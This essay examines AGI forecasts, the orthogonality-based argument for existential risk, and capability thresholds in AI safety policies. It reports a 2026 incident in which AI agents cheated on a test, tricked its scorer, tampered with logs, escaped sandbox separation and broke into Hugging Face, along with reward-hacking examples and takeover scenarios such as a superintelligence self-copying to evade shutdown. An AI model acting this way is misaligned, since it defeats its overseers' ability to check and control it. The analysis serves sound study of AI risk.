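In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group based in Berkeley, surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. It emailed about 18,500 working addresses and offered $50 for taking part. The invitation was vague about the subject, so that people with strong opinions about AI's future wouldn't be more likely to reply. 2,778 researchers responded, or 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the results in a journal in October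 2025. The figures looked new, although the opinions were already two years old.

Some respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. Others estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which it calls full automation of labour. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

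| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by (2023 survey) | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by (2023 survey) | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by (2022 survey) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% chance by (2016 survey) | 2061 | 2136 |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The year 2047, often called the median forecast, is when the averaged curve reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's answer.

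If machines could do every task in a surgeon's job better and more cheaply than a surgeon, they could presumably do the job. Full automation should therefore be at least as likely as high-level machine intelligence by any given year. In the researchers' answers, however, full automation comes 69 years later. The gap was more than 60 years in all three surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, which had only 352 respondents.

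An earlier version of the 2023 results, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) under the same title, contains another mismatch. Respondents thought AI would need 27 years, until 2050, to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. That is three years *after* the date for machines that can do every task. (AI solved one of these problems, on fluid flow, in September 2026.)

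### Where the gap might come from

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, where AI has since made some of its fastest progress. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general.

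Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. This difference probably explains little of the gap. The curve for tasks reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it should be at about 30% in 2037, when the curve for occupations is at 10%. For the risk of disruption alone to lower 30% to 10%, respondents would have had to believe there was roughly a two-in-three chance that a war or some other disaster would derail AI research within 14 years.

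Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations", or estimated when employers would replace people, despite the instruction. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, which is the reading the survey tried to rule out. Language models drafted most of the report, so this mistake is weak evidence about what the respondents thought, but it shows how easily the distinction between feasibility and adoption is lost when others repeat the result.

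Even with the definition fixed, the format of the question changed the forecast. Half of the respondents received probabilities and filled in the years, and they forecast an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years. The other half received years and filled in the probabilities, and their forecast did not reach an even chance until 34 years.

The milestones forecast for 2047 and 2116 are both much more demanding than most definitions of AGI, which don't require a system to do every task or to cost less than human workers. Neither year is therefore a good "date of AGI". A writer can also pick the earlier date to make AGI sound close or the later one to make it sound distant.

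The survey is more useful for showing how opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the definition of high-level machine intelligence stayed the same, but the forecast date moved 13 years earlier. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but respondents from the original two venues had similar opinions to the rest. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts have moved earlier under several definitions and methods, and they trust this trend more than any particular date.

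### Forecasts with written conditions

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by agreeing in advance on what will count. Anthony (2020) set four conditions in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a question on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts. A companion question about the first "general" AI system sets four harder conditions.

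| Question | Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize | Probably met, since GPT-4.5 passed a similar test |
| Weakly general | Do well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system knows what a pronoun refers to | Met |
| Weakly general | Match the top quarter of students in SAT mathematics, working from images, with fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data | Easily within AI's ability, but the training limit is hard to check |
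| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | The main obstacle |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try to expose the machine | Unclear, since GPT-4.5's test was much shorter and used only text |
| General | Assemble a complicated model car with a robot body | Probably the main obstacle |
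| General | Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions | Almost certainly met |
| General | Solve programming problems with its first answer | Almost certainly met |

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted all of the weak conditions except the Atari game as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, whereas the question requires a single system to meet all four conditions. Astra could probably meet these three by itself, but confirming that would require knowing how many SAT papers were in its training data.

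At least some forecasters once saw the Turing test as a bigger obstacle than an old video game. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called it the hardest condition because it was the only one with an opponent. whybyfire's blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* says the forecasting question "seems resolved in spirit" since 2020, when one system could write fluently and another could play Atari games well.

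Astra has the general ability that the Atari condition was meant to detect, or something close to it. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize. That doesn't guarantee success at *Montezuma's Revenge*, because the ARC games are turn-based and the Atari game requires well-timed jumps. No company has much to gain from running the test, so the question could stay open long after a system can pass.

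Forecasts seem to depend on how general AI is defined. In late October 2025 the Metaculus community expected weakly general AI in October 2027 and general AI in June 2033. By mid-2026, before Astra's release, the date for general AI had moved more than two and a half years earlier, to November 2030, while the date for weakly general AI had moved only one month, to September 2027. The Decoder once reported that a forecast for weakly general AI had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, and January 2026 has now passed.

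Metaculus also asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligence will arrive. In mid-2026 the estimate was 28 months, which would mean the beginning of 2030. Together, these forecasts would put superintelligence several months *before* general AI, though adding medians isn't strictly valid and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question. The order still makes some sense if a machine can be brilliant at research before it has robotic hands that can build a model car.

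Someone also has to judge whether written conditions have been met. The copy of the conditions for general AI in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, from March 2026, requires an average of 90% on the exam questions. An older copy, in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, also requires at least 75% in every subject. The older copy allows the question to be settled by a demonstration, a vote by a committee of three, or a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system can meet the conditions. Brockman's announcement of the AGI era wouldn't settle it, because he didn't claim that Astra could assemble the car.

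### Surveys that leave AGI undefined

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, reported that 76% of the people it surveyed thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Critics of the AI companies often quote this figure, usually without defining AGI.

The survey result is hard to interpret without a definition of AGI. A respondent who thought of AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as a child could reasonably give a different answer from one who had OpenAI's charter in mind. "Current approaches" is ambiguous too. OpenAI credits Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". These all existed in 2025, but developers have changed how they use them. Someone who was in the 76% could now say that Astra isn't AGI, or that it is AGI but took more than scaling. The survey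 is good evidence that many researchers doubted the companies' plans in 2025, but it doesn't show whether they were right.

Other researchers have replaced AGI with a narrower milestone. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities about systems that can do the work of today's AI researchers. The group is too small to produce a reliable date. The researchers still disagreed about the timing and the risks, but they were all discussing the same kind of system.

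A narrow milestone can be vague as well. *hurtling through 2026* checks a set of older forecasts against events. One was that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems did so with perfect scores. Another was that AI would write a ten-hour text adventure that the forecaster considered as good as a particular classic. Two AI models judged that this hadn't happened yet, but only the forecaster can settle it.

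Better-worded definitions won't remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and use the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

### How to read a forecast

Before comparing two dates for AGI, it helps to check the following:

1. *The resolution criteria.* These are the conditions that would make the forecast right or wrong. If the forecaster hasn't given any, the date could mean almost anything. If there are several conditions, the hardest one largely determines the date, even if it has little to do with why people care about AGI.
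2. *The reference class.* The definitions from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all leave it open, as Fletcher and Khan (2026) note in *Pathways to AGI*. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that was more specific. Machines had to beat the median person paid to do the work, on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. They only had to do so collectively, so a large collection of narrow programs would have counted.
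3. *The cost condition.* AI Impacts requires machines to be cheaper than people, while Metaculus sets no price. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3, for example, cost far more per game than the human testers did. A system like that could meet a condition about ability years before it met one about cost.
4. *Ability or use.* Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability from its wide deployment and from its effects on society. After American factories began to adopt electricity, it took two to four decades for productivity to rise across the sector. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.
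5. *The probability.* In the AI Impacts survey, 2027 and 2047 belong to the same forecast. A government preparing for a dangerous technology may care more about the 10% date than the 50% date.

The AI Impacts date of 2047 is more than 16 years later than the Metaculus date of November 2030, partly because the two forecasts define the milestone differently. One person could consistently expect an AI to talk like a human and build a model car in 2030, and machines to become better and cheaper than people at every task in 2047. Some of the gap is real disagreement, because the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts answered before most of the recent progress.

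## Whether risk arguments keep one meaning of intelligence

Many people forecast superintelligence because they fear it could lead to human extinction. The usual argument for this fear combines a claim about how capable AI will become with a claim about what goals it could have. Both claims contain the word "intelligence", and if the word means something different in each, the conclusion doesn't follow.

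Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the standard argument like this:

1. Developers could realistically build superintelligent AI, and people wouldn't be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Existential risk here mainly means the risk of human extinction. The opening premise, which Müller and Cannon call the singularity claim, goes back to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. The other premise is the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom stated in 2012. According to this thesis, an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any goal. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and turns the whole Earth into paperclips, people included.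 Under the thesis, great intelligence wouldn't rule out such a goal, but that doesn't mean anyone will build such a machine.

### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon think the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis are both true, but in different senses of "intelligence". Bostrom defined superintelligence by comparison with human performance in virtually all domains, so the singularity claim is about *general intelligence*, which is like human intelligence but greater. When he explained the orthogonality thesis, however, he used "intelligence" to mean roughly *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at finding ways to reach a goal one already has. The two premises then don't combine into a valid argument, because the word changes meaning between them.

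Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using the same meaning of intelligence in both premises, but they think this fails with either meaning.

If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People can think about their goals, decide that some aren't worth pursuing, and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could realize there are better ways to spend a life. A system far better than people in virtually all domains should be able to change its goals in the same way.

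If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim is doubtful. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but threatens nobody, because it only evaluates moves on the board. To be dangerous, it would have to "widen the frame" and consider, for example, robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon imagine an improved program, AlphaGo+++. The risk argument requires this program to realise "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon see no reason why it could have the first thought but not the second.

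They accept that very capable instrumental AI could do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly, and that they may have missed a sound argument for existential risk.

### Why an intelligent agent might keep a bad goal

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental. A superintelligent paperclip maker could reason about ethics, but it might have no reason to act on its conclusions.

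Suppose the paperclip maker considers whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for judging this is its present goal, so it will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be keeping the goal it has. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash the paperclip maker unless it takes up ecosystem protection, and offers to maintain a mountain of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker agrees because doing so leads to more paperclips.

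Häggström deals with AlphaGo+++ similarly, arguing that the program could consider the thought that killing all humans is bad without accepting it. The more intelligent someone is, the less likely they are to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", and killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged, then it is false that killing everyone is bad, and a very intelligent program wouldn't believe it.

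People revise their goals, but this is weaker evidence against the claim than it first seems. Häggström suggests that we do so partly because we don't know clearly what we want. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, adds that we don't revise our most basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, point out that many people in history threatened large parts of humanity without ever re-examining their aims. If generally intelligent people often have terrible goals, generally intelligent machines could too.

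The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the paperclip maker couldn't recognise a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips. He admits that this reply is partly circular. It assumes that an AI can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. He also says that most of his reasoning would fail if three disputed claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

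Parts of it are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards *internalism*, the view that someone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something will have a reason or motive to do it. But Dung argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, not a prediction about how anyone will behave. A professor of ethics could give excellent advice and feel no urge to follow it. Internalists would say that the professor isn't really making moral judgements, but the professor would behave the same way. Likewise, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and still kill people.

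Moral truths might not favour us anyway. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom in which only pleasure matters. A perfectly moral superintelligence might then replace us with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. As a compromise, Bostrom proposed setting aside one galaxy, such as the Milky Way, for people and animals.

Häggström's repair makes the argument valid by giving "intelligence" the same meaning throughout. But both premises still have to be true when "intelligence" is used in the instrumental sense.

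### What the agents of 2026 add

In the repaired argument, the singularity claim is that developers could build systems so good at reaching their goals that people couldn't control them. In 2021 the clearest examples of superhuman instrumental intelligence were game-playing programs, and it was fair to ask how such a program would ever take anything outside its game into account.

That question has become easier to answer since July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI and Hugging Face hacking incident* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises findings by investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research. Within four hours the agents had developed a universal way to cheat on the test. They then worked together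 for days to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, although they were running in separate sandboxes that should have kept them apart.

The agents clearly widened the frame, looking past the puzzles to the scoring system, the logs and one another. Any thought some of them gave to whether this was good didn't prevent the break-in. An AI system can evidently go far beyond its assigned task without arriving at better goals, which Müller and Cannon doubted.

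The incident is much weaker evidence that AI would be out of human control. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and nothing suggests that they had a lifelong aim like the paperclip maker's. Greater capability also doesn't make such behaviour unavoidable. Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it kept to its authorised targets in the OpenAI tests where Sol, without its usual safeguards, often strayed. This fits the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a more capable model can have better or worse goals than a less capable one, but it also suggests that developers have some influence over which goals a model has.

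In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess an objection to the claim about control called the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. On this argument, people would have several chances to stop a superintelligence before it could kill everyone. They would first have to build it, give up control over the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have dangerous weapons, and fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, advised against building a doomsday computer.

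Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, reply that a superintelligence could get past most of these checkpoints. It could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons facilities, manipulate people and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. They infer much of this from Bostrom's definition, because a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains must also exceed them at planning and persuasion.

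The inference is correct only for a system that meets the definition. Recent AI systems are better than nearly everyone at mathematics and at finding software flaws, but it doesn't follow that they can also manipulate a government, so each ability has to be tested separately. Someone who calls such a system superintelligent because of its proofs, and then uses the definition to claim that it is irresistibly persuasive, has changed the meaning of the word.

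Swoboda and colleagues find the earliest checkpoint more promising. Using it would require people to recognise that a system would be dangerous before they built it, and to agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

Bales and colleagues don't rely on the definition. In their version of the argument, an AI needs to be highly capable at tasks useful for gaining power, a property they call "supercapability". It doesn't need a unified general intelligence, consciousness or humanlike desires. A large population of cooperating AI systems might also gain power through numbers, or people might hand power over because the systems were useful. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, examines an argument with two premises,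 that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Neither premise mentions intelligence, so the argument avoids the ambiguity that Müller and Cannon found, but a defender still has to explain why powerful systems would have destructive goals.

### From possible goals to likely ones

The orthogonality thesis can't provide that explanation, because it covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. A surgeon could secretly want to kill patients, but few people refuse operations for that reason. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, finds an ambiguity between possibility and likelihood in a formulation by Stuart Armstrong, who has defended the thesis. Armstrong probably meant that high intelligence can be combined with almost any motivation. The more natural reading,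 according to the post, is that high intelligence is almost equally likely to come with any motivation.

Bostrom's wording is cautious too. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, notes his repeated use of "more or less" and separates two versions of the thesis. The strong version holds that nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, while the weak version requires only that this be true in *some* environment. The blackmailed paperclip maker is a counterexample only to the strong version, since it could have kept its goal if nobody had threatened it.

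The risk argument does not depend on the full form of either version. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a more modest claim, that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or anything else in particular. This claim is hard to deny, but showing that the danger is large also requires showing that training often produces bad goals.

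Dung finds some evidence for the thesis in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for certain results. Developers can make a system excellent at pursuing almost any reward this way, including a pointless one. Bales and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. Its designers rewarded it for points, so it steered in circles to collect them instead of finishing the race. Even a well-chosen reward can produce the wrong goal. Another system learned to collect shields to protect itself from monsters, and kept collecting them in places that had no monsters. Dung leaves open whether developers could use any reward they liked to train a system with a wide range of complex real-world abilities. If only some rewards worked, intelligence and goals would be less independent than the thesis suggests.

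*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis altogether and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that intelligence evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and evolved intelligence always comes with values. But a wasp that lays its eggs inside a living caterpillar also has values in this sense, so even if all intelligence comes with some values, those values could be terrible for us.

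With these repairs, the argument looks something like this:

1. Developers may well build AI systems that surpass people at the tasks most useful for gaining power.
2. Neither great skill at those tasks nor current training methods guarantee goals that are compatible with human survival.
3. Systems with incompatible goals might try to gain power, and people might fail to stop them.
4. There is therefore a risk that AI will destroy humanity.

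None of these statements contains the word "intelligence", and evidence about real systems could make each of the first three more or less plausible. The conclusion does not specify the size of the risk, which Häggström puts at around 10% over the next hundred years. Bales and colleagues say that such arguments are meant to make their conclusions plausible, not to prove them.

### A review of 81 papers

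In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examine the assumptions in the academic literature on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched two large indexes of academic journals, Scopus and Web of Science, for papers that mentioned AI along with phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 results, including 45 duplicates. They kept 110 of the remaining 188 papers after reading the abstracts, and 81 after closer reading. At least two of the three researchers read every paper in the final set.

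They report several common assumptions:

- *AI competes with people.* Authors treat success in games and benchmarks as steps towards overtaking humanity.
- *AI will gain a mind.* A considerable proportion of the papers link the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. One expects AI to become aware of its own mortality.
- *The future is calculable.* One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another suggests that language-based agents could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%.
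- *AI develops by itself.* Almost no paper discusses the chips, money, ownership and politics on which AI depends.

Bareis and colleagues consider much of this speculative and say it treats machines as if they were people. They conclude that the predicted catastrophes are "wishful worries" rather than plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

The review is good evidence that peer review hasn't kept weak arguments out of this literature. It is harder to say how common these arguments are, because Bareis and colleagues use phrases such as "many papers" instead of counts. They published the list of papers, so someone else could count them.

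Finding bad assumptions in an argument removes a reason to believe its conclusion, but doesn't show that the conclusion is false. People once avoided marshes because they thought bad air caused malaria. They were wrong about the air, but the marshes were still dangerous. Bareis and colleagues say that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, so it is surprising that they end by judging them implausible. The difference between a bad argument and a false conclusion limits what a study of texts can establish about machines, as does Hacking's distinction between an idea and the thing it is an idea of.

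The charge of anthropomorphism is fair against a paper that predicts AI will fear death, but it does little to weaken the standard argument. Bostrom explicitly leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. Comparing a machine's abilities with ours isn't anthropomorphic either, just as we can say a crane is stronger than a person without thinking it has muscles. Müller and Cannon's objection is arguably more open to the charge, since they expect a machine to reconsider its goals on the grounds that people do.

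The complaint about chips and money is stronger. A paper that predicts a runaway increase in intelligence should explain where the computers and electricity will come from. One of the few exceptions in the sample, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that growth will run into physical limits and shrinking returns from research. If so, people might have more time to react, but slow progress can still lead to dangerous systems.

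A search of indexed journals also misses much of the case for existential risk, which is in books, reports and online essays, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover every view in the field, and that critics of these ideas seem to publish elsewhere. The sample may therefore leave out some of the strongest work on both sides. It also ends almost two years before the Hugging Face incident, so none of the papers could use evidence from it. The review doesn't seem to have received a published reply yet.

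### Which criticisms defeat the argument

An objection defeats the argument if it shows that even the argument's best wording has a false premise. The Moral Realism Tall Order would do this if moral truth also favoured our survival, and so would a reliable checkpoint, but nobody has established either.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that "goal" also has two meanings, much as Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" does. On his view, evolved creatures have lasting drives and a deep impulse to preserve themselves, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on the context. He holds that current AI systems want nothing beyond their programming and would wait forever if nobody asked them anything. One reader replied that chatbots had recently given way to agents, which pursue goals for longer and longer periods. The Hugging Face agents kept working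 for days and seem to have needed only a target. Defenders of the risk argument should therefore say what they mean by a goal, but Boudry's distinction would defeat the argument only if such targets could never lead to a lasting, large-scale pursuit of power.

Most of the other philosophical objections also require changes in wording. Müller and Cannon give a good reason to state which abilities matter instead of relying on "intelligence", and the difference between possible and likely goals is a reason to discuss how developers train AI. Another such objection is what Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI endangers us only through human failings, such as carelessness and malice, so we should work on those and needn't devote much to studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every bad decision counts as a failing,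 the claim is trivially true and doesn't tell anyone what to do. Preventing the worst mistakes may also require studying superintelligence. Still, the argument is a good reason to include the people who build and release AI in any account of the danger.

The remaining criticisms concern the people who make the argument and the effects of making it. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) attributes bold predictions about AI partly to vague theory, but also to the worldviews of the people involved and the temptation to exploit the turmoil around AI. Gebru and Torres make a similar criticism in their account of the ideologies behind AGI. These criticisms affect how much to trust someone who makes the argument, but not whether its premises are true.

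The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is also of this kind, because even if it were entirely right, it would be a reason to talk less about extinction and would not change the size of the danger. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the complaint. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They also point out that California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which does cover catastrophic risks. That weakens their evidence, although a legislature can pass both kinds of law.

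## Risk analysis without a single AGI threshold

Analysts can estimate existential risk without using the term "AGI", just as defenders of the argument for existential risk can make it without the word "intelligence". A common method is to multiply the probability that AGI arrives by the probability of a disaster if it does. Both probabilities depend on what counts as AGI, and an analyst can easily take them from people who define it differently.

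### One definition per calculation

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2040 from which humanity never recovers. The analyst considers three definitions of AGI and gives each its own pair of numbers, all invented here:

| Definition of AGI | Probability of arrival | Probability of catastrophe given arrival | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at most work done at a screen | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
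| Can do all the work of AI researchers | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Far exceeds every human in virtually all domains | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The system that automates AI research contributes the most risk, although it is neither the likeliest of the three nor the most dangerous.

Suppose the analyst finds a forecast that gives AGI, meaning a system that can do office work, a 0.9 chance of arriving, and a book about superintelligence that puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.3. Multiplying them gives 0.27, more than five times the largest product in the table. The opposite mistake, combining the lowest arrival figure with the lowest harm figure, gives 0.002. In both cases the figures refer to different kinds of system, but this is hard to spot because the arithmetic is correct and both sources use the term "AGI". Surveys make the mistake easier, because respondents can give very different dates for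 milestones that sound alike.

The harm figure in each row of the table covers only catastrophes caused by systems that meet that row's definition and none of the stricter ones below it. No catastrophe appears in two rows, so the analyst can add the products to get a total risk of 0.098.

Someone else might count every catastrophe that follows the arrival of the office-work system, including those caused by later, stronger systems. If the three systems arrive in the order the table lists them, the chance of catastrophe given that the first one arrives is 0.098 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, instead of 0.02. Both figures are right, but a person who asks "How dangerous would AGI be?" could mean either.

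### Abilities instead of a label

Helen Toner, a policy researcher who was on OpenAI's board when it fired Altman, argued in a 2026 essay that it is time to stop using the term AGI. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related concepts. As in Irving's comparison with the Bay Area, the term was precise enough when AI systems were far from meeting any of its definitions. Today's systems meet some definitions but not others, so the term now means different things to different people.

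Toner thinks people mostly use the term for two purposes. One is to predict that everything will change once AI reaches some point. For this she recommends naming the point and explaining why it matters, and she offers four candidates:

- *Fully automated AI research*, which could lead to an intelligence explosion.
- *AI as adaptable as humans*, which could cause massive and permanent job losses.
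- *Self-sufficient AI*, which wouldn't need people for energy, chips or anything else, and could therefore dispense with them.
- *AI that is conscious or otherwise matters morally*, which should change how we treat it.

These four milestones pose different risks and have different requirements, so a single date for AGI can't stand in for all of them. Self-sufficient AI would need power stations and factories that run without people, but an AI system could matter morally without controlling any machinery. Some milestones would also be harder to recognise than others. For example, there is no accepted test for consciousness.

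The other purpose is to convey that AI still has a long way to go. Toner is willing to use "superintelligence" for this because, although it is also fuzzy, it is still far enough away to indicate a direction. One of her readers replied that people were already stretching that word too, and Microsoft's use of the phrase "medical superintelligence" suggests the reader is right.

Toner also likes vivid milestones, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. Growth that fast would be obvious, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

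AI companies have developed a more practical substitute. A *capability threshold* is a named, testable ability that triggers a safeguard or a decision, whether or not anyone calls the system AGI. Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety policy of this kind, in September 2023, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four thresholds:

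| Threshold | What would cross it | Some planned responses |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | AI that can significantly help someone with basic technical training to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | Filters that block dangerous requests, and controls on who is exempt from them |
| New chemical and biological weapons | AI that a well-funded team could use in place of one of the world's few leading specialists | Similar protections for more kinds of request, and advice to policymakers on early detection |
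| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI with enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe | Public reports on what the systems can do, how they tend to behave and how the company monitors them |
| Automated research | AI that replaces top research teams or dramatically speeds up their work | Much stronger security, and records of all critical AI development |

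The threshold for misaligned AI depends on how a model is used as well as how capable it is. A company could cross it by giving an existing model access to more of the company's computers, without making the model more capable.

Anthropic defines the threshold for automated research in the most detail, and for now applies it only to research on AI. The company would cross it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. It would also cross it if AI capabilities improved at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI was doing the research.

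In Anthropic's example of doubling, if computing power and the efficiency of training methods each tripled in a normal year, their combined effect would grow ninefold. At twice the rate, two normal years of growth would fit into one, so the combined effect would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold. This standard is more specific than most definitions of AGI because it sets which tasks count, which people are in the comparison and how much the system may cost.

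### Who decides that a company has crossed a threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen current models do. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

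A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR (2026), which tested the model before its release, also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's assessment is about a particular model, so it is consistent with the later statement about where the company's research is heading.

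There had already been some disagreement about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In August the company reported that progress had sped up less than twofold. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. According to Zinner, METR considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

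This dispute is much narrower than the one about whether Astra is AGI. METR and Anthropic used the same definition and disagreed about a measurement, so better data could resolve their disagreement. The November decision is harder to check because it depends on forecasts. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing the company's forecasts for future models, and Anthropic hasn't told the public which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. An analyst can treat the decision as evidence that well-informed people expect very fast progress, but can't yet use it to estimate how fast.

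### Two cases that did not depend on AGI

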